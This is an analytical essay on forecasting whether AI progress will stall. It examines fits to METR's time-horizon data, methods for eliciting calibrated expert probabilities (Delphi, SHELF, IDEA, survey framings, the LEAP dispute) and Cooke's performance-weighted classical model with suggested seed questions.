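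A flat line at 120 minutes would pass through all four intervals. This exaggerates the problem somewhat, since the intervals mostly reflect which tasks METR chose, and all the models faced the same tasks. Still, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* is right that the measurements show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods, and an inflection in mid-2025 is a change over a few months.

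### The implied ceiling and what followed

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the date that Ge and colleagues found implies a ceiling. A straight line between o3 and Grok 4 puts the horizon at about 103 minutes on 6 June 2025. The ceiling is then about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours. (The fitted curve may be a few minutes off at that date, which would move the ceiling by twice as much.)

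METR had already published a higher value in its January update, dated eleven days before the preprint, which gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. That alone didn't refute the ceiling, because the interval around that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* that it had too few long tasks to set a confident upper bound.

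Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is much harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), published less than six weeks after the preprint, puts the model's horizon at 719 minutes. METR measured this on its newer tasks, which tend to give recent models longer horizons. Switching to those tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase among the recent models METR tested on both sets. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same 55% brings it to about 320 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

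The 12-hour figure is uncertain too. Without the tasks METR has made public, it drops to 7 hours 11 minutes (431 minutes), still above the raised ceiling. METR also thinks it may have overestimated how long people need for the longest tasks. Its rough correction would cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it can't rule out a cut of 60%, which would bring Opus 4.6 down to 288 minutes. The ceiling could therefore still hold, but only with adjustments close to the extreme. The 12-hour figure is at least below the 16 hours above which METR calls its measurements unreliable, although METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the newer set of tasks as "nearly saturated".

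The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives Ge and colleagues first place in a "hall of fame" of misidentified sigmoids, with a chart that shows the next AI model far above their curve. Ge and colleagues had offered a plateau only as a possibility, but they did claim that the inflection had already happened, and that now looks wrong. The post also includes the UN's population forecasts, which repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they then kept falling.

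METR's original exponential also forecast poorly. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max onwards, it would have been about 225 minutes when Opus 4.6 came out, or 350 after the 55% adjustment. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice the adjusted figure. The two-part model was close to the exponential until July, so it missed by about as much. Ge and colleagues were right to doubt the seven-month exponential, but growth was faster than that, not slower as they had expected. It is harder to check whether reasoning passed an inflection in June 2026, because models near the frontier are now at or beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

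Other analysts have compared curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and attributes it to reasoning models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curve shapes to METR's data up to December 2025. Under one, which levels off, AI almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while under the other three it eventually reaches any horizon. All four had practically the same predictive accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.067. Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original paper, suggested that data from before 2023 would favour some shapes over others, but refitting the curves with all the AI models included left the four about equally good.

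These results don't conflict, because a trend can accelerate for years and still have a ceiling higher up. Ge and colleagues were therefore right that METR's data can't rule out a plateau. Nobody should have used those data to predict when a plateau would come, because they contain too little information about it.

### Trends made of several S-curves

Their more durable argument is that performance can keep growing exponentially even though every method levels off, if new methods multiply the gains from old ones. Suppose each method eventually improves performance tenfold and a new one takes off every two years. Performance then grows about 3.2-fold a year as long as new methods keep arriving. If the next one doesn't come, the trend stalls within a few years, and the earlier data contain no warning.

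Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a fixed number of equally steep sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of the product is roughly the number of sigmoids that haven't levelled off yet. With three sigmoids, it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. So a fixed set of similar methods produces growth that slows in steps, which isn't quite exponential. METR's trend has sped up, which requires later methods to be more powerful than earlier ones or to arrive faster. Ge and colleagues' fitted model allows later methods to be more powerful, since each part has its own steepness.

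Anyone who extends METR's line is therefore predicting that new methods will keep coming. They did for decades in aviation, where the speed record rose through three or four generations of engines. According to Astral Codex Ten, the record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether AI will get another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

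### Better ways to estimate a ceiling

Sandberg and colleagues mainly recommend using evidence other than the curve to learn about the damping. For example, a disease can't infect more people than the population contains. If people mix at random and each patient initially infects R₀ others, the epidemic begins to die down once 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught it, or two thirds when R₀ is 3. Doctors can estimate R₀ from similar diseases before case numbers show any sign of levelling off, though the estimate will be rough for a new disease.

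*METR time horizons now 10x/year* makes such an argument about AI, predicting that the growth of time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computing power. Developers can quickly raise that share from 1% to 10%, but it can't exceed 100%, so computing power for reinforcement learning can eventually grow only as fast as the total. The prediction may be wrong, for example if another method takes over, but it rests on a constraint that people with access to the companies' budgets could check.

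Without such evidence, a forecaster should spread her probability over a wide range of ceilings. A common assumption for a quantity of unknown scale is that the ceiling has a 1/m chance of being more than m times the current level. The median is then twice the current level, and there is a 10% chance of a ceiling more than ten times as high. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, this assumption gives about a one-in-four chance that the ceiling is above Opus 4.6's 719 minutes. Sandberg and colleagues think a median of twice the current level is often too low, and suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection as a lower bound unless damping is likely to set in early. The forecaster Theodore Modis recommends running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling. That should reduce false alarms but lead to more missed stalls.

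Astral Codex Ten applies the same idea to the date when AI scaling will end. If scaling began in 2019, it has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two. But Astral Codex Ten counts from the trend's last change, and METR's trend sped up in 2024. Counting from then, the chance of another change within two years is 50%, and that change could be a further acceleration.

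Forecasters should also test any fitted ceiling by refitting the curve to data truncated at several dates, much as Farmer and Lafond hindcast costs. Ten of the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used came out before 2025, so the team could have fitted the curve to those ten and predicted the other five. Ten points would give a very uncertain ceiling, but the test would show whether the estimated inflection date is stable. If the date gets later with each new cut-off, as it did in the simulated epidemic, the forecaster should discard it.

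## Experiments on how to ask experts for probabilities

Forecasters can rarely tell from early data where a trend will stop, so they have to ask people who know the technology. The answers depend heavily on how they ask. In AI, describing nearly the same milestone in different words has moved the median forecast date by decades. Psychologists have tested many ways of asking, but mostly on questions whose answers they could check within minutes or months.

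### Ranges that are too narrow

In a typical experiment, participants estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy review such experiments and report that the 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

People can be overconfident even about subjects they know well. Psychologists asked IT professionals and UC San Diego students to give ranges as answers to questions about the IT industry and the university. On the topic they knew, people centred their ranges closer to the truth but also made them narrower. These two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

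The form of the question matters more. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared several ways of asking for the same 80% range. Some participants gave both ends in one answer. Others answered two questions, one asking for a number with a 90% chance of being too low and the other for a number with a 90% chance of being too high. A third version also asked for a middle value. Each extra question seems to make people search their knowledge again and find evidence they had missed.

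| Format | Who answered | Truth inside the 80% range | Width, compared with the width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | General participants | 39% | 40% |
| Two questions | General participants | 57% | 62% |
| Three questions | General participants | About 66% | About 75% |
| Four-step question | Health and ecology experts | 68% | 78% |

The last column assumes that errors follow a normal curve. An 80% range should then extend 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the best guess, while a range that contains the truth only 39% of the time extends 0.51. Soll and Klayman also concluded that some ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been.

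The four-step question comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). An expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, and then states how confident she is that the range contains the truth. This takes advantage of people's tendency to doubt that their ranges are as reliable as they were asked to make them. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment in which Teigen and Jørgensen had people construct 90% ranges and then asked how often such ranges would be right. Participants gave much lower figures, such as 50%.

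Experts who choose their own confidence level end up with ranges that aren't comparable, so the organisers rescale them:

new distance from best guess = old distance × (target confidence / stated confidence)

Suppose an expert's best guess for a slowdown is 2032, and she is 60% sure it will happen between 2029 and 2038. To get a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from her best guess to each end of the range by 1.5, which gives mid-2027 to 2041.

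Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three small studies, two with epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. The experts estimated rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations compared with a three-number question at a fixed confidence level, but the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true effect could be tiny. Part of the gain may come from the rescaling, which widens the range of anyone who says they are unsure. The order of the steps doesn't seem to help much. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports three experiments with 550 people, in which giving the range before the best guess made no consistent difference to accuracy.

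Organisers can also ask for a 70% range instead of a 90% range. Budescu and Du found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide.

Another method does without ranges. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge divide all possible values into intervals and have people give a probability to each, with the total fixed at 100%. For the date of a slowdown, an expert might answer as follows:

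| Before 2028 | 2028–29 | 2030–32 | 2033–39 | 2040 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 20% |

The organisers get an 80% range by trimming 10% of the probability from each end. This expert's range starts in 2028 and has no upper limit, because she put more than 10% on the last interval. Asking her for two dates would have forced her to name an upper limit she didn't believe in.

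In Haran's first experiment, the same people assigned probabilities to intervals, gave 90% ranges, and separately estimated the 5th and 95th percentiles. Ranges built from the interval probabilities contained the true value significantly more often than ranges from the other two formats. This advantage remained when he changed the span of the scale and the number of intervals. People who had assigned probabilities to intervals first also considered a broader range of values when they later gave 90% ranges.

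Hu and Simmons (2023) have since questioned whether spelling out a full distribution itself reduces overconfidence. They objected that earlier tests had changed several things at once, and in their own experiments, mostly on sports results and other people's preferences, spelling out a distribution did not reliably help. Even if they are right, experts can still use the method to put a probability on "never".

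*More-Or-Less Elicitation* replaces direct estimates with a series of choices between values. Software then works out which values are consistent with the participant's choices. In four experiments, one of them on forecasting, this method produced less overconfident ranges and more accurate best guesses than eight methods that asked for numbers directly.

A better question can help someone recall half-remembered facts about the Nile, but nobody has a date for the end of AI scaling to recall. The surveys of energy costs suggest that ranges for trends lasting years are also too narrow, but they did not compare question formats. It is therefore reasonable to expect overconfidence in forecasts of a stall, but much less safe to assume that a four-step question would reduce it as much as it did for epidemiologists.

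### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

A panel needs rules for what its members see and when they may talk. An *elicitation protocol* is the organisers' fixed procedure for obtaining and combining the members' answers.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. A facilitator then sends them a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, so that a famous professor's view carries no extra weight. The experts revise their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much. The result is usually the median of the last round.

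Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. Final Delphi answers were more accurate than a simple average of separate forecasts in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Many of the participants were students who answered almanac questions. Moving towards the group's median is a good idea for people who don't know much about the subject, but less clearly so for experts who share a blind spot. For example, ten rounds of Delphi might not have changed the forecast of 11.5 GHz that chip engineers agreed on in 2001.

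Delphi panels can also lose many of their experts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used Delphi to set research priorities for AI forecasting. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 answered four open questions. Four facilitators merged the answers into lists and sent them back for comment. The experts then rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, and 12 finished, or 38% of those invited. Because research priorities have no right answer, the study can't show whether Delphi makes AI forecasts more accurate.

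SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on discussion among experts. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it for workshops with a handful of experts. The facilitator first reviews the evidence with the experts and trains them in judging probabilities. Each expert then privately writes down a lowest and highest plausible value, a median and quartiles (the values that divide the range into four equally likely parts). The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group. After discussing why they differ, the experts agree on one curve. This curve should represent what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and it needn't match any expert's own view.

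The group discussion in SHELF can bring out a constraint that only one expert knows about, which averaging the experts' separate answers would mostly hide. It can also let a persuasive expert who is wrong sway the whole group. SHELF is hard to test because a workshop produces one probability curve per question, and measuring calibration takes dozens of curves.

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines features of both. Experts look into the question and give a private first estimate, using the four-step format for quantities. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and check whether they understand the question the same way. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average these instead of asking the experts to agree. The organisers can weight all experts equally or give more weight to those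 with better track records.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 on 14 future quantities and events at the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly allocated 76 people of varying expertise to eight groups, collected their estimates remotely, and scored them once the outcomes were known. Group averages almost always did better than individual estimates, and both improved in the second round.

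The success of the averages isn't strong evidence for IDEA, because it is partly a mathematical necessity. When forecasts are scored by squared error, the average forecast can never score worse than the individual forecasts do on average. If two experts give a slowdown a 10% and a 50% chance and the slowdown happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. Their combined forecast of 30% scores 0.49. The improvement in individual forecasts between rounds is more informative, since averaging alone can't make individuals more accurate. But every group used IDEA, so the experiment doesn't show whether it works better than Delphi or SHELF, or whether letting experts revise their forecasts without discussion would have helped as much. The outcomes were also known soon afterwards, and none of them was the end of a trend.

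### Training and teams

The Good Judgment Project ran much larger experiments. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held a forecasting tournament on world events. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues entered it with thousands of volunteers. They randomly chose which volunteers received training in probability, and which worked alone or discussed the questions in online teams.

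The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of the untrained. A 10% improvement lowers a score from 0.20 to 0.18, which is modest but took little training. Working in teams helped more, though Mellers and Tetlock had worried that teams would fall into groupthink. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone in the first year.

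After each year, Mellers and Tetlock put the most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams. These were the first superforecasters, and they stayed accurate in later years. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues still recruited superforecasters mainly from this group for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The elite teams did very well, but Mellers and Tetlock had chosen the members for their accuracy, so comparing these teams with others doesn't isolate the effect of working with talented people.

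The questions generally covered events between a month and a year away, and forecasters could update their answers as news came in. They also found out quickly when they were wrong. Someone who forecasts that AI scaling will slow by 2032 gets almost none of that feedback. Starting from how often similar events have happened should still help, but this requires a record of similar trends, and existing databases leave out many that stalled.

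### All tasks, all occupations

Changing the question can affect forecasts far more than training the forecasters. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for all occupations until 2116.

Under both definitions, respondents were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, although the occupation question may sound as if it also requires firms to use the machines. Because an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

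The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about a surgeon may make people notice difficulties that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that instruction seems unlikely to account for the 69-year gap. The survey wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

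A second effect comes from how each question is framed. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents name the year by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that it will be reached within 10, 20 or, say, 40 years. Half the respondents got each version. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers.

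| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given number of years |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| All occupations | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Half the respondents, chosen at random, were asked when machines would have an even chance of doing all tasks, and they answered 20 years. The other half were asked how likely this was within a given number of years, and they answered 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Asking for a probability instead of a date therefore doubled the forecast time to an even chance.

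An older experiment suggests that neither framing is clearly the right one. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to name a low and a high value for each quantity, so that the true value had a 10% chance of being below the low one and a 10% chance of being above the high one. Those 10% events happened 24% of the time, so the group was overconfident. A second group was given typical values from the first and asked how likely the true value was to lie beyond them. Their probabilities averaged 34% for events that happened 26% of the time, so they weren't confident enough. Although these quantities could be checked quickly, the experiment is a good reason to ask both ways and compare the answers.

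### Turning answers into one curve

Analysts have to fit a curve to each respondent's three answers and then combine the curves into one. Adamczewski tested how much these steps matter.

AI Impacts had fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three answers. Such a curve generally can't match all three answers, and Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of the responses. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Yet when he replaced the gamma distribution with curves that passed through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

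How he combined the experts' answers mattered much more. AI Impacts had averaged the probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose five experts give a slowdown by 2028 chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. Either figure alone would hide the split in the panel, since 32% suggests a serious risk and 5% suggests almost none.

A third way is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives much more weight to very small and very large probabilities. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the result is 3.2%. If the first expert changes her answer to 0.1%, it falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. But many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the geometric mean zero, so Adamczewski couldn't use this method without first replacing the extreme answers.

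His preferred version combines the questions on tasks and occupations and uses the median. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. With AI Impacts' method, the corresponding dates for tasks alone were 2031, 2047 and 2110. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, but is much more confident that analysts should show how much experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%, a range that is more informative about expert opinion than either 50% date.

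### The dispute over "slow" progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first LEAP survey, which gave experts three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day and can make a song as good as one from a major label, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The survey had no option for less progress than the slow scenario. On average, the experts gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

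Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Forecasters on the site Metaculus, for example, didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Placing such a scenario at the bottom of the scale may lead people to treat it as the least progress that could happen. Bouchard also pointed to an earlier survey by the institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" beside examples of rare events.

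Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that panellists had to choose the scenario closest to their own forecast, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Murphy added that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that the extinction example was about measuring very small probabilities. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that 28% was too low for most respondents to have seen the slow scenario as a high bar.

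Bouchard replied, reasonably, that people could also have cited a 95% vote for "slow" as proof that respondents had seen past the wording. Measuring the effect of the wording would require giving a random part of the panel a different version of the question. Murphy said the institute was running such tests within LEAP.

A separate problem concerns what the numbers mean. The survey did not ask for the probability of each scenario. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030. The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Under a squared-error score, her best answer is

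0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

That is well above the 23% she believes. If the score were the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question, and others probably had too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had presented the averages as the chances of each scenario, but the institute corrected both the announcement and the report.

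Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel's verdict because a forecast of AI progress "in general" can't be scored unless somebody decides what happened. He also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rested on many other questions. titotal accepted both points but would also have asked directly for the probability of each scenario, which reveals what experts believe even if nobody can score their answers.

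Karger and colleagues later reused the three scenarios in their survey on the economy, but asked for probabilities that had to add up to 100%. They contacted people whose answers were inconsistent and let them revise. Economists on average gave slow progress a 38.6% probability and rapid progress 14.0%, and superforecasters gave 45.0% and 12.6%. Both groups were less optimistic about AI progress than the LEAP experts, but they were different people answering later, so the change of wording may not explain the difference.

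### What a question about a stall needs

None of these figures gives the probability of a stall. If AI had stopped improving in late 2025, "slow" would have been the closest description, but "slow" would also fit steady progress that reached exactly the level described. An expert who gives "slow" 28% could put the chance of a stall at 2% or at 25%. In LEAP, that expert could even put it above 28%, because the figure is a forecast of how other panellists will vote. A survey about stalls therefore needs a separate option for little or no progress, defined by a measured growth rate.

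A question about when a trend will stall also needs to allow for the trend not stalling in the period covered. One way is to ask first whether the event will happen and then when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

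The 2050 date doesn't account for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. If the medians are treated as one person's forecast, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the probability on the second question reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. For a stall, which many experts may think unlikely before the end date, the gap between the two dates could be much larger.

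In AI Impacts' survey, asking for the probability by a fixed year made milestones look further away than asking for a year did, which implies slower progress. If the same effect applies to stalls, fixed-year questions would make a stall look further away too, which implies *faster* progress. Organisers who concluded from the survey that fixed-year questions make experts too pessimistic about AI progress would then correct their stall forecasts in the wrong direction.

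A better check is to split a panel randomly into two groups and ask them opposite versions of the same question. One group could give the chance that growth falls below half its earlier rate by 2030, and the other the chance that it doesn't. The two average answers should add up to 100%. If they are 30% and 50%, they fall 20 points short, and the implied chance of a slowdown is 30% from the first group and 50% from the second. The organisers should publish both figures.

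## Weighting experts by track record and scoring forecasts that have not resolved

After collecting a panel's probabilities, organisers have to combine them. Equal weights give the best-calibrated expert no more influence than the worst. Organisers could instead weight experts by past accuracy, but hardly anyone has a record of forecasting AI slowdowns. They can build a record by asking experts questions to which the organisers already know the answers, or look for signs of skill in forecasts that nobody can check yet.

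### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the best-known weighting method, the *classical model*, at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Analysts have since used it for volcanic eruptions, food-borne diseases and melting ice sheets. Experts answer the questions that matter to the organisers, along with about ten *seed questions* from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

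For each quantity, an expert gives three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. The three values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if she is calibrated.

Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, explains how to compare these expected shares, p, with the actual shares, s. The measure is relative entropy, which is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge:

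I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

If the expert is calibrated and the N seed questions are independent, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a value at least as large as hers. The table shows two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | 2N × I | Calibration score |
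|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Eva | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Finn | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12.35 | 0.006 |

Eva's figure is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.5 ln 1.111), and the range that contained no true values adds zero. Half of Finn's 90% ranges did not contain the true value, usually because he guessed too high.

Eva's score of 0.68 means that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly 68% of the time, so her answers give no reason to doubt her calibration. An expert whose ten ranges all contained the truth, with five true values above the expert's medians and five below, would score only 0.55, because having no misses is weak evidence that the ranges are too wide.

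An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke adds an information score. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and widens it a little at both ends. If wᵢ is the share of this background interval that one of an expert's four ranges takes up,

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ)

Say that the background interval runs from 0 to 100. Eva's values of 20, 40 and 80 give an information score of 0.28, while Finn's 45, 50 and 55 give 1.76. The analyst averages these scores over the questions and calculates the weight:

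weight = calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off

If these information scores are typical of the two experts, Eva's weight is 0.19 and Finn's is 0.011, so she counts about 17 times as much even though his 90% range is a sixth as wide as hers. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands within a panel, but information scores change slowly. An expert would have to make a 90% range roughly half as wide to double the information score.

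The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. In a common variant, the weights also vary by question, so an expert counts for less where she gives a wide range. The cut-off is needed to make the weight a proper scoring rule in the long run. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions.

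### Performance weights or equal weights

Experts' scores on these tests vary greatly. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. Only 140 of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistical tests, but most panels had at least one or two such experts. Cooke writes in *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

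Performance weights almost always beat equal weights on the seed questions used to set them, but this is weak evidence that they work better on other questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 when a study has ten seed questions. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. In a typical study, their score was 44% higher. Cooke and his colleagues later found that performance weights scored higher in 42 of 49 studies.

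The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower forecasts. On the test questions in the 49 studies, equal weights were better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43 for performance weights. In the 33 earlier studies, performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights. The better choice depends on the user. A firm choosing between two sizes of data centre needs a narrow range, but a lender who mainly fears an outcome outside the range may be better off with equal weights.

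In 2008, Robert Clemen questioned whether performance weights work out of sample. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not when they extended the test to 40. In 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that unequal weights were unlikely to help much because expertise is so hard to measure reliably.

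Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the tail that was removed. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over ten tosses, the weighted forecast looks about a hundred times worse than a constant 50%.

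The test is unfair, but the example also shows a weakness of performance weights. If ten new tosses came up five heads and five tails, the 68% forecast would still give those results only half the probability that a constant 50% forecast would, because the weights were based on too few questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and his colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

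Cooke and his colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are due to luck. They shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel 1,000 times and compared the real panel with the shuffled ones. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better. Cooke and his colleagues also take it as evidence against equal weights, which doesn't quite follow, because ten questions may still be too few to identify the better experts.

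Cooke invented the method and co-wrote most of this evidence, but he and Colson point out that some of the critics' software does not reproduce the standard program's results. A more basic limitation is that nearly all the tests use one set of seed questions to predict another, so they can't show that the weights work for questions nobody can answer yet.

### Which seed questions would suit AI?

Good seed questions test the same kind of judgement as the real ones. Cooke and his colleagues advise describing the measurement that would answer the real question if it were practical, then looking for similar measurements that somebody has made but not published. Organisers asking about AI slowdowns could try the following.

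| Seed question | What it tests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in data-centre spending in a quarter not yet reported | Knowledge of inputs | One surprise can affect many such questions |
| The time horizon of a model that METR has tested but not published | Knowledge of recent progress | Says little about breaks in the trend |
| Gains from tenfold more training compute in a laboratory's unpublished tests | Understanding of scaling | The laboratory has to cooperate, and its staff may know the answer |
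| Growth of an unnamed past technology in the five years after a cut-off | Judgement about trends that may break | Experts may recognise the technology |

The last kind seems the most useful, provided that some of the technologies stalled. If all ten questions came from a period when AI spending and capabilities kept exceeding forecasts, experts who always expect fast growth would get most of the weight, and the panel would be particularly likely to miss a stall. Too many stalls would favour pessimists for equally poor reasons, so organisers should choose the technologies before looking at the outcomes.

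Seed questions about AI are also far from independent. Suppose demand for chips unexpectedly jumps and pushes ten true values into the range between an expert's median and her 95% value. Her calibration score would be about 0.001, and her forecasts would almost certainly get zero weight, even if each of her ranges was reasonable. Mixing AI questions with questions about older technologies would reduce this problem.

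*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of 22 experts that people struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. The workshop considered generalist forecasters as partial substitutes for specialists, and AI systems that simulate experts. Seed questions could test specialists, generalists and AI systems in the same way, but an AI system may have seen the answers in its training data.

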